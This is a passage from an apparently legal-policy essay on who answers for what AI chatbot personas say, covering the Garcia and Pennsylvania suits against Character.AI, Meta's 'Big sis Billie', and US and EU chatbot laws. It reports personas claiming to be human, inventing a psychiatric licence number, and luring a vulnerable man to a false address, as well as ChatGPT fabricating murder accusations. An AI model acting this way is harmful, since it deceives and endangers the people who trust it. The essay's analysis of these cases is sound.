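Strict product liability applies only to products. American courts have generally refused to count ideas and words as products, even when they are sold in physical form. Conway cited cases in which families had sued over deaths they blamed on a video game and *Dungeons & Dragons* books, and lost. But a Florida trial court had treated the Lyft app as a product when a man hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the app had distracted the driver. His claim concerned how the app worked rather than any idea it expressed.

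Garcia objected to the app's content, namely sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. She also objected that the app didn't check ages, had no way to report problems, didn't let users exclude indecent material, and gave its characters human mannerisms such as "Uhm" and a stammer. Conway held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects like these "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The Hangzhou court, by contrast, had classed a general chatbot as a service.

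The Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement from Garcia's side, describes the core issue as whether the language model itself is a defective product. Conway's narrower holding concerned the app and let Garcia try to prove a defect.

Conway added that the harmful conversations had been possible only because of the alleged design defects. That reasoning could erase the distinction she had just drawn, since a novel, too, can upset a reader only because somebody printed it. A better test is whether the complaint would still hold if the character had said something else. The lack of an age check would be a fault whatever the characters talked about, whereas an objection to one cruel sentence would fail this test.

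Human mannerisms and a habit of insisting on being real are harder to classify as design or content. They consist of words, but nobody at the company wrote them; they result from how it trained the model. Engineers can measure how often a character claims to be human across 10,000 conversations and can reduce the rate without suppressing any opinion, so such a tendency is closer to design than to content.

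A hostile lawyer can describe almost anything a model writes as a tendency, which endangers free speech. For example, a tendency to criticise the president is also measurable. Courts would have to look at what the tendency is, and could much more safely act against deception about plain facts, such as whether the user is talking to a person, than against political or artistic ideas.

### The free-speech defence

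All the defendants argued that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, barred the whole lawsuit. They said that users have a right to receive what the characters say, whether or not a chatbot has rights itself, and that a ruling for Garcia would take that right away from millions of adults. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as a beer seller had once been allowed to assert the rights of the young men a state had barred from buying its beer.

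The company then had to show that the characters' output was speech. It compared the characters to computer-controlled figures in video games and to people on social media, both of which courts have protected, but Conway thought it hadn't explained why "words strung together by an LLM" express anything. She drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a platform that leaves its decisions to an AI is still making an expressive choice. Conway was "not prepared" to call the output speech at that stage, but she left open whether it could be.

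Critics objected to the ruling at once. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, argues that it was mistaken. An earlier AEI article reports the company's argument that courts had consistently dismissed cases blaming media companies for harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by FIRE, an American free-speech group, calls Conway's analysis cursory and notes that the company had no automatic right to an immediate appeal.

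The critics have the stronger argument on whether chatbot output is speech. Conway had just accepted that the users' rights were at stake, and a reader can learn from a text even if no human chose each word. If the output weren't speech, a state could forbid chatbots to discuss abortion or an election, and their users would have little basis to object under the First Amendment.

But Garcia did not have to lose. Courts can award damages for some kinds of speech, such as defamation, and states can punish businesses for deceiving customers. Requiring an age check or a reporting button doesn't restrict which ideas a character may express. The precedents about films and games are also an imperfect fit, because a film shows every viewer the same scenes, while a companion responds to what a particular child has told it and may ask him to come back.

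Whether free speech protects a chatbot's output remains an open question. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, a woman whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University is fighting the same defence in a case about ChatGPT. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that a federal judge in California has said algorithms predicting which posts will interest a child aren't protected speech. That ruling is about selecting other people's posts, so it offers limited guidance on words a model has written.

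### A settlement, then a bankruptcy

Garcia's case was settled before it reached a jury. She agreed to settle with the company, both founders and Google, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026 that Clare Duffy reported for CNN in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The defendants also settled four other cases. Fortune (2026) reported that the terms were undisclosed and that the filings contained no admission of liability. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

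No court has decided whether the app was defective, whether it caused Sewell's death, or how to share responsibility among the four defendants. Conway's order does not bind other judges. It is useful mainly for showing which claims can survive an early challenge and why companies might prefer to settle.

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a commentary on the order, law professor Eric Goldman suggested that such cases might either give families false hope through early wins or overwhelm the AI industry. The industry has survived, but Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It had also struggled to make money, so the lawsuits can't be the whole explanation.

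The bankruptcy raises the question of who answers for a persona after someone else buys it, a question that hardly arises with a shop's chatbot. On 2 December the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the buyer of its platform, brand and models. Adult users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories under the deal, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A court hearing on the sale is due on 7 and 8 December.

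The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A sale on those terms generally leaves past claims with the old company, to be paid from the proceeds. The winning bid for the platform was a little over $32 million, and Disney bid another $20 million for a licence and certain other assets. Someone harmed in 2025 might therefore have no claim against the company running the same character in 2027, even though the character will seem unchanged to users. That makes it much more important whether a rich backer such as Google can also be held liable.

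### Should the author of a character answer for it?

Neither Conway's order nor Pennsylvania's complaint identifies who wrote the characters. According to Garcia's complaint, a custom character relies mainly on the company's programming and training data, although the user's description influences it.

Suppose a teenager writes a character called Dr Frost, a grumpy psychiatrist in a fantasy hospital, and shares it as a joke. A stranger asks Dr Frost whether it has a medical licence, and the model makes up a licence number. The teenager didn't write that answer, can't see the conversation and can't test the model, so it would be unfair to hold her responsible for it. If an adult instead writes a character that gives out a real clinic's name and tells people to stop taking their medicine, he has supplied the dangerous falsehood himself and should answer for it.

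Even then the platform would share the responsibility, because only it can check all 18 million characters, block false claims about licences in every conversation, and find the people who have read those claims. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) considers the extent of a platform's duty to police such characters a significant open question.

Evelyn Douek, who studies platforms' rules on speech at Stanford, told Reuters in *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (2025) that letting a user post troubling content differs from producing it. When a user writes a character, the platform hosts the description and produces the replies. Section 230 therefore gives the platform a much better argument about the description, which the user wrote, than about the replies.

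### "Big sis Billie"

Meta ran the persona "Big sis Billie" on Facebook Messenger. It was a variant of one that Meta had created with the celebrity Kendall Jenner, so no user could share responsibility for it. RNZ (2025) published the Reuters investigation into what happened to Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey. He had had a stroke nearly a decade earlier and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood.

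In romantic chats, the persona repeatedly told him it was a real woman, invited him to its apartment and gave him an address, according to Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025). He set out in the dark to catch a train, fell on the way, and died of his injuries three days later. His daughter Julie told Reuters she could understand a bot trying to hold someone's attention, perhaps to sell something. "But for a bot to say 'Come visit me' is insane," she said, as quoted in The Decoder's *Meta's human-like chatbot personas can mislead users and result in real-world harm*.

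Livia Garofalo, a researcher at Data & Society, pointed out in Tech Policy Press that Meta's written rules for its chatbots did not explicitly restrict a bot from insisting it was real or suggesting a meeting. Meta trained the model, created the original persona and released it to the public, so the moral responsibility is clearly Meta's, whatever a court might decide about the causes of his fall.

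Meta's earlier personas changed their life stories to suit the listener. Fortune (2025) reported that one called Liz presented itself as queer and Black to the columnist Karen Attiah and as Italian American to a white friend of hers. An invented biography isn't always a deception. Readers of a novel don't feel cheated by one, but they all see the same biography. Liz's users had no way of knowing that it told other people something different.

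### A psychiatrist with a false licence

In spring 2026 a Pennsylvania state investigator searched Character.AI for "psychiatry" and chose a character named Emilie. Its description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired. The character mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess if medication might help, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It then claimed to have studied at Imperial College London, to have practised for seven years and to hold a Pennsylvania licence, and it gave an invalid licence number.

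Pennsylvania sued the company on 1 May 2026 under a law that bars anyone without a licence from claiming to be authorised to practise medicine. The state doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed, and it is seeking an order to stop, not damages. The complaint treats the company, not the character, as the unlicensed practitioner. Quartz (2026) reported that the state described the suit as the first in the country to focus on chatbots presenting themselves as medical professionals. No ruling had been reported by early December.

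Texas had already opened an investigation into Character.AI over chatbots posing as mental health professionals, according to Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general warned 13 companies that giving mental health advice without a licence is illegal, according to Tech Brew's *A chatbot posed as a doctor*. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, in what Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls the first state lawsuit over chatbot harm.

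After the bankruptcy filing, a coalition of states told the court that they would want any buyer to remove characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or lawyers, among other conditions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The states worry that a new owner could abandon safety measures the old one adopted voluntarily.

Garcia's case shows that a false licence can matter less in a private lawsuit than it seems to. Sewell had used a character described as a licensed therapist, but the complaint didn't specifically allege that he believed the character was licensed. It alleged that he believed the characters were real, and Conway let the deceptive-practices claim proceed on that basis. Pennsylvania, by contrast, doesn't need to prove that anyone believed Emilie.

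### Does a fiction notice cure the lie?

Character.AI responded to Pennsylvania by saying that its characters are "fictional and intended for entertainment and roleplaying" and that every chat carries prominent disclaimers. This is a reasonable defence for much of what happens on the app. An actor who plays a surgeon isn't practising medicine, and many adults want a vampire or a ship's doctor to stay in character. The investigator had also created a character of his own to talk to Emilie, so the company could argue that he was role-playing too.

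But a television surgeon doesn't ask viewers about their symptoms or offer to assess whether they need medication. The investigator's question about Pennsylvania was also about the real world. Alston & Bird think the defence may struggle because the character's claims about its licence and abilities were so specific. A user can see a general notice at the top of a chat that the characters are made up, but if they then ask directly about a licence and get a number, that false answer is more recent and more specific than the notice.

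A notice also helps only people who can understand and remember it. Garcia alleged in her complaint that Sewell, like many children his age, wasn't mature enough to understand that the character was not real. Wongbandue had cognitive impairments, and the persona contradicted any notice each time it told him it was a woman. A warning in the first message would do little for a user like him later in a long conversation.

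The remedy is for a character to drop the fiction when someone sincerely asks whether it is human, whether it has a licence, or whether they can meet. Software will sometimes misjudge sincerity, so it should err towards the truth. Doing so briefly interrupts the game for an adult who is playing, but keeping up the fiction might lead someone who believes it to board a train to meet the character. New York's senate passed a bill in May 2026 under which a company could not escape liability merely by notifying users that a chatbot isn't human, according to Dechert, another law firm. The bill was still awaiting action in the state's other chamber that June.

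### Correcting a companion without hurting its user

A companion's false statement can be harder to correct than a shop's wrong return period, which takes one email to fix. Someone who has confided in a companion for a year may have built part of their daily life around it, so the correction can itself do harm.

Two studies of companion apps give some idea of the risk. In February 2023 the app Replika abruptly stopped its companions from doing erotic role play. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, who is not the Character.AI founder, studied the reaction with colleagues in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). Many users felt that their companion had become somebody else, and those who felt this tended to mourn and to think less of the "new" companion. In *Deletion, departure, death* (2024), Jaime Banks collected accounts from 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that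 closed in 2023. Some took the closure as the loss of software, while others described it as the death of someone they loved.

People who post in a forum or answer a survey about a lost companion are probably more attached than most users. More importantly, Replika removed a feature and Soulmate shut down, so neither company was correcting a falsehood. Many of these users knew their companion was software and grieved anyway. The studies are therefore good evidence that sudden changes of personality can hurt people, but weak evidence that learning the truth about a companion does.

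This suggests correcting the facts at once and changing the personality slowly. If a companion has told someone that it is a woman with an apartment, the company shouldn't wait for a gentle moment. The companion could write:

> I'm an AI character, not a person. I was wrong to tell you that I'm real. I don't live anywhere, and nobody will meet you at the address I gave you. Please don't go there.

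Like Fernhill's message, this one contains no claim of feelings. The companion's ordinary tone and the shared memories can stay. If a user seems confused or at risk, a trained person should follow up, because someone who has believed the companion for months may not believe its denial.

If the company needs to change the relationship, for instance by ending romantic role play, it can give notice, explain the reason in its own name and let people save their conversations. Character.AI did some of this when it ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. It announced the change about four weeks ahead and set a daily limit, starting at two hours, that was to shrink until the cut-off. This was kinder than an overnight change, but if the product itself is dangerous, each extra week keeps vulnerable children talking to it.

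Companion apps keep accounts and chat histories, so they can trace their users, which was mostly impossible with New York City's chatbot. Emilie had logged about 45,500 interactions by April 2026, and the company could search them for claims about a licence and write to the people who had received one. But the same records contain intimate confessions, and in November 2026, 42 attorneys general opposed a sale of users' chats, as Constantin reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (2026). Searching automatically for false claims about a licence, with staff reading only the matching passages, would expose much less than giving investigators whole conversations.

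The company has since promised that no under-18 accounts will go to the buyer. By March 2025, over 2.1 million American accounts had a declared age under 18, but the states believe that many other minors were classified as adults. Minors who gave their real age will therefore lose their characters and their history with them, but those who claimed to be adults may keep talking to theirs under the new owner.

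## American state laws on what chatbots say

Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI's maker under a general law on medical licences. Utah, California and New York have passed statutes written for AI. Two of these statutes remove a defence that companies could otherwise raise after something has gone wrong, and two specify what companion apps must show their users.

| Law | Whom it binds | What it requires | Who enforces it | Price |
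|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's AI chapter, first version 2024 | Businesses dealing with consumers, and people in licensed occupations | No blaming generative AI for a breach of consumer law; disclosure of the AI in some situations | The state's Division of Consumer Protection | Up to $2,500 per violation, and up to $5,000 for breaching an order |
| California AB 316, 2025 | Anyone who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm | No arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously | Whoever brings the lawsuit | No penalty of its own |
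| California SB 243, 2025 | Companies that offer companion chatbots to users in California | A notice that the companion is an AI, a self-harm protocol, and extra steps for known minors | People injured by a violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more, plus legal fees |
| New York's companion law, 2025 | Whoever operates or provides an AI companion | A notice at the start and every three hours, and a self-harm protocol | The attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day |

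### No blaming the machine

Utah acted first. Since 1 May 2024, a business accused of breaking the state's consumer laws has not been able to defend itself by arguing that generative AI "made the violative statement" (*Generative artificial intelligence*, Utah Code, 2024). A year later the state replaced that section with a longer chapter, *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Utah Code, 2025), which keeps the rule.

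The rule carries no penalty of its own. If a furniture shop's bot invents a discount, the division must still show that this broke a consumer law, and the penalty comes from that law. The AI chapter's own fines are mainly for failing to disclose the AI. A business must disclose it when a customer clearly and unambiguously asks, so a business whose bot denied being AI to 40 such customers could be fined $100,000. Therapists and others in licensed occupations must disclose the AI before the conversation starts if it will collect sensitive data or give personal advice on matters such as health, money or law. The 2024 version required them to do this in every case.

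A company is safe from enforcement of these disclosure rules if its bot identifies itself as an AI at the start of a conversation and throughout. This safe harbour doesn't cover what the bot tells customers about prices or refunds.

California's AB 316 applies beyond consumer law. It added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, which bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If Moffatt had sued Air Canada under this law, the airline could not have suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. According to *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the bill's author had in mind cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm.

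Suppose a hardware shop's bot tells a customer that two cleaning products are safe to mix, and the fumes injure him. The shop can't defend itself by saying that the model came up with the answer by itself. It can still dispute causation, for example if the customer mixed the products before he read the answer, or argue that nobody could have foreseen the answer. It can also argue comparative fault, by a supplier who had switched off a safety filter, for example, or by the customer if he ignored the label. A jury that put 10% of the fault on the customer would normally reduce a $50,000 award by $5,000.

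The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which is about right. AB 316 creates no new claim, so the customer still has to prove negligence or some other wrong. The law may mainly affect juries, because defendants in California can no longer invite them to blame the AI, as some mock jurors did in the accident experiment. Defendants can still try to blame the victim or the user.

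Foreseeability will probably cause the most trouble. A developer who says "nobody could have predicted that our model would write this" is presenting evidence the statute allows, but that argument is close to saying that the model acted on its own. A sensible court would ask what the company tested and what earlier complaints it had received. The general unpredictability of language models shouldn't be enough, because the company knew about it when it released the product.

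### A notice every three hours

*Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), the text of SB 243, defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. If the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human, the company must clearly say that it isn't. The company must also maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service.

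If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell them that they are talking to an AI and remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. It must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

New York's law has been in force since 5 November 2025, according to the state's General Business Law. *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI laws, requires a notice to users of every age at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and then every three hours. An adult who talked to an AI companion from eight in the evening until three in the morning would see three notices in New York, at eight, eleven and two, but might see only one in California.

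Neither law prohibits a persona from contradicting these notices by telling an adult that it is a real woman, as Big sis Billie did. A user could argue that a notice isn't "clear" if the companion keeps contradicting it, but a court would have to accept that argument.

A July draft of California's chatbot bill was stronger than the final law. The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis of that draft, describes a requirement for disclosure before any interaction and again every three hours, without limiting it to minors. The draft also required companies to take reasonable steps against emotionally manipulative ways of keeping people engaged, a requirement the final law drops.

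Business lawyers had the opposite concern. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned that a bot with a mainly commercial purpose might count as a companion if customers could also use it for company. The final law exempts bots used only for customer service, but that exemption might not cover a supermarket assistant that chats about its mother, as Woolworths' Olive did. New York's definition is less likely to cover a shop's bot by accident, because a system must remember the user, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters to qualify.

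The two states also differ in who can enforce the rules. In California, anyone injured by a violation can sue, and the $1,000 minimum makes a small claim worth bringing. If each missed reminder counts as a separate violation, an injured teenager who missed two could claim at least $2,000. In New York, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the penalties go to a suicide prevention fund, so a harmed user needs some other legal claim to get any money. From 1 July 2027, California will also require companies to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they have.

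No enforcement action or judgment under either companion law had surfaced by early December 2026. The biggest recent state action over a chatbot used ordinary consumer protection law. On 14 October, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts, alleging that it designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by being agreeable, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped plan attacks. The states were Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia; Florida had sued in June (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system could be perfect.

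Iowa's attorney general also accuses OpenAI of falsely claiming that ChatGPT is safe. That accusation concerns the company's own statements, so the state can pursue it without settling who is responsible for what ChatGPT says. The allegations are unproven.

### What New York will ban in January

On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much stricter law for children, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, bill 9051-B (New York State Senate, 2026), lists twelve "unsafe" features. A chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is human, is alive or has human emotions. It may not claim to be an authority figure or to have a personal or professional relationship with the child. The list also covers flattery, sexual material, and encouragement to keep the conversations secret or avoid professional help.

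This is the first of these New York and California laws to prohibit the false statement itself rather than require a notice beside it. It also reaches further than its title suggests, because a company must withhold the listed features from every user, including adults, until it has determined that the user isn't a minor. A user's own claim to be an adult isn't enough.

The definition covers any generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation, not only companion chatbots. Customer-service bots are exempt if they are "unable to respond" on other topics. A delivery company's bot that writes poems on request, as DPD's did, would probably not qualify for the exemption.

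The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, compensation, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it. A company can't use its terms of service to shift liability to its users. If affiliated companies have structured themselves to avoid paying, a court can make each of them liable for the whole amount. Garcia, who alleged that Character Technologies was a shell for its founders, had to look for evidence of a similar arrangement.

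Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and media, called the New York law the strongest of its kind in the country. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told Levy that several of the law's categories were broad or undefined and left it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

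Gluck has a point. The law also bans outputs framed as the chatbot's "personal opinions", so a homework helper that writes "I think your second paragraph is stronger" might violate it. A more serious problem is the ban on using personal or health information that a child gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. Read literally, it could stop a chatbot from taking into account that a child mentioned suicide the day before, though its purpose is presumably to stop companions from deepening a bond. The attorney general can make rules under the law and should address that case early.

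California took a different approach in September 2026. Levy reports that one of its new laws requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit. The package also limits chatbot sessions, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). An audit can catch dangers that nobody thought to list, but a parent can more easily tell whether a company has broken New York's rule. New York's legislature also passed a five-year moratorium on AI-enabled children's toys, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*.

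The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for the New York law, says large technology companies "killed or gutted" similar bills "in state after state" that year. The New York bill passed the legislature unanimously.

### The bill about false doctors

New York has tried for longer to deal with personas like Emilie, the character that claimed a psychiatrist's licence in Pennsylvania. Senate Bill 7263 and its Assembly version, A6545, were originally much broader. In March, Yolin (2026) explained in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* that the original would have barred chatbots from giving any "substantive" response that only a licensed person may give. People harmed by such advice could have sued.

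The New York State Bar Association's Committee on AI and Emerging Technologies backed the bill in a January 2026 *Memorandum in Support*. The Business Council of New York State objected that the bill would cover products that had never claimed a licence and had openly told users they were AI. Because the sponsor had said the target was impersonation, the council asked for the bill to be limited to that. The Bloomberg Government opinion article *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* argued that courts would have to guess where information ends and legal practice begins.

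The critics were right about the first version. A bot that correctly told a tenant how much notice a landlord must give could have put its owner at risk, and many tenants have no lawyer to ask instead. The amended text, now the same in the New York State Senate and Assembly, gives the critics most of what they wanted. A company may not "knowingly permit" its chatbot to impersonate a real or fictitious professional in a way that would be unlawful for a person. The amended text removes the right to sue, and the attorney general would enforce the law with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Telling users they are talking to an AI would still be no defence, but the company would not be liable if a user had deliberately got round its safeguards.

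The word "knowingly" could make violations hard to prove. The bill presumes that a company knows a chatbot can't lawfully practise medicine, but not that it knows what its chatbot has been claiming. That knowledge would be easy to prove if a character's public description read "Doctor of psychiatry", but harder if a model made up a licence number in a private chat, at least until somebody complained.

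The Senate version went to the Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), and was still there in late November. A new version, *Senate Bill S10675* (New York State Senate, 2026), followed in August; it lists more professions and is in the same committee. Bills that haven't passed when the two-year session ends this month will have to be reintroduced. Dechert mentions existing laws on AI and licensed professions in Nevada, Illinois and Tennessee, which cover fewer professions than New York's would.

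### Does anyone have to correct the answer?

None of the four laws in the table requires a company to correct a persona's false statement or to tell the people who received it, and neither does New York's new law for children. The companion laws come closest, with notices that correct the false belief that the companion is human, but these notices don't mention any particular statement the companion has made. The reports due in California from 2027 will count crisis referrals but not false answers.

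A court could fill part of the gap. In Utah, a judge can issue an injunction and order a company to pay the money it made from a violation to the people injured. Judges in California and New York can also issue injunctions under the companion laws. Any of these injunctions might require a letter to everyone who received a false answer, but only after somebody had sued over a violation and asked for the letter.

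In 2024, Meta's chatbot invented sexual harassment allegations against several New York lawmakers. City & State (2024) reported that lawmakers responded with a bill to make companies warn that AI output may be wrong. The bill would not have required companies to correct false output.

Senate Bill 5668, *An act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2025), comes closest to imposing a duty to correct, but it hasn't passed. It covers chatbots that stand in for a human representative. Whoever owns, operates or deploys one could not disclaim liability when its misleading or incorrect information costs a user money or causes other demonstrable harm. The company would also have to make sure the chatbot's answers matched the company's formal policies. But it would avoid liability if, within 30 days of notice of the harm, it corrected the information and "substantially or completely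 cured the harm" to that user.

This bill would have helped Moffatt. If the email of 5 February 2023 counted as notice, Air Canada would have had until 7 March to fix the chatbot and refund the difference. The airline admitted within three days that the chatbot's words were misleading, but it did not refund the money. The bill also covers government bodies, so New York City could not have used its chatbot's beta label as a defense against a restaurant owner who lost money by following the chatbot's advice. A waiter whose tips the owner kept could not recover them under the bill, because for financial loss it protects only the chatbot's users.

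The 30-day rule gives companies a good reason to act fast, but only for customers who complain. If a shop's bot gave 400 people the wrong return period and one of them wrote in, the shop could correct the answer, compensate that person and owe the other 399 nothing until they noticed the mistake themselves. The bill would be much better if it protected a company only after the company had made a reasonable effort to tell the others.

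The bill also excludes developers that only license their technology, so the company the customer dealt with would be responsible for the whole claim. This is simple for the customer but doesn't address faults that only the developer can fix. An early Assembly text, in *Assembly Bill A222A* (New York State Senate, 2025), applied only to organisations with more than twenty employees. The Senate bill has no such limit, so it would also cover a small shop that had bought a chatbot.

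The Senate bill has had no recorded action since going to the Internet and Technology Committee on 7 January 2026, according to PRIA's *Relates to liability for misleading, incorrect, contradictory or harmful information*. It too will lapse at the end of the session.

### Washington's campaign against state AI laws

In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against state regulation of AI. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and threatened to withhold federal money from states with burdensome rules. But Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* points out that an executive order doesn't override state law the way an act of Congress can. In late October 2026 Levy reported that Congress was doing little to regulate AI and that Trump was still warning the states not to. The state laws therefore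 remain in force unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

The task force is supposed to argue that state laws interfere with commerce between states or violate the First Amendment. Neither argument looks strong against Utah's rule or AB 316, because neither dictates what a chatbot says and both apply equally to local and out-of-state companies. Requiring a notice that a companion isn't human should also be fairly safe from challenge, since companies often have to give customers plain facts.

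New York's law for children is the most exposed to legal challenge. Its drafters dealt with the commerce argument by excluding conversations with users physically outside the state. The speech argument is harder to answer because the law bans not only telling a child "I'm a real person", which the company knows is false, but also expressing opinions or flattering the user, which covers a great deal of harmless conversation. The law has a severability clause, so a court could strike down the ban on opinions and leave the ban on pretending to be human in place.

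## What European Union law requires of those behind a persona

While American states have begun to write laws specifically for chatbots, the European Union relies mainly on three broader laws, and none makes a company answer for everything its persona says. The AI Act addresses whether people know they are interacting with an AI. Data protection law covers false statements about a living person, and product liability law covers injury, damaged property and lost data.

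### Telling people that it is an AI

Article 50 of the AI Act imposes four duties that matter for personas, two on the provider and two on the deployer. A shop that commissioned and branded its persona can count as the provider.

| Duty | Who owes it | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| Let people know they are dealing with an AI | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Put machine-readable marks on generated text, images, audio and video | Provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for systems already on the market before August |
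| Disclose deepfakes | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| Disclose generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

The first duty doesn't apply where it is obvious from the circumstances that a person is dealing with an AI, according to Glenbrook's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*. An email from "Sam" or a "Customer Happiness Team" doesn't make that obvious, so Cursor and the toilet-paper company would both need a notice in Europe today. The notice must be clear and reach people no later than their first interaction, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Unlike New York law, Article 50 doesn't require a reminder every three hours. It also doesn't expressly forbid a companion to contradict the notice a month later by claiming to be a woman with an apartment, though a regulator could reasonably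 decide that the user no longer knows the companion is an AI.

The fourth duty has an exemption for text that people have reviewed or placed under editorial control, provided a person or company also holds editorial responsibility for it. A publisher that relies on this exemption will find it hard to defend itself in court by saying the software wrote the text, because it avoided the label by taking responsibility for that text. The exemption covers only text, so a broadcaster whose editor approved the script must still disclose an AI presenter whose face counts as a deepfake. An avatar of a real journalist clearly counts as one, but an invented anchor is a harder case, because the Act defines deepfakes as content resembling existing people, places or events.

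The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. It delayed only one Article 50 duty, machine-readable marking, and only for systems already on the market, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes. That delay ended on 2 December, so all four of the article's duties now apply in full. A new ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent took effect the same day, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The ban would probably have covered some of the images Grok made a year earlier.

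A company that breaches Article 50 can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, and none of that money goes to the person the persona misled. Individuals can report a breach to the authorities, but the Act gives them no claim for damages. It regulates how companies put AI on the market and use it, and leaves compensation to other laws. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended text, shows that the Act leaves data protection and consumer protection law in place.

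Damages under Article 50 would in any case help few victims of a false statement, because the article requires companies to disclose that they are using AI, not to ensure that what it says is accurate. Air Canada's chatbot could have disclosed that it was an AI and still given Moffatt the wrong refund rule. Grok's post about Campact's funding would probably count as text on a matter of public interest, but labelling it as AI-generated would not have helped the association's reputation.

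### The man ChatGPT called a murderer

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires accuracy, but only of information about living people. Under Article 5, the "controller", meaning whoever decides why and how to use such information, must keep it accurate and take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate information about themselves corrected. Neither article helps Campact or the Munich publishers, which are organisations, or Moffatt, whose complaint was about a refund rule.

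Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to kill a third, and was serving 21 years in prison. Nobody had ever accused him of a crime. ChatGPT did get his home town and the number of his sons right. The gap between the two ages was also close to a real one in his family, according to the *Complaint* (2025) that the Austrian privacy group noyb filed for him with Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025.

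This would be a weak defamation claim, because Holmen is the only person known to have received the answer from ChatGPT. The accuracy principle applies whether or not anyone else read it. In the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, Holmen says he was most frightened that somebody could read the text and believe it.

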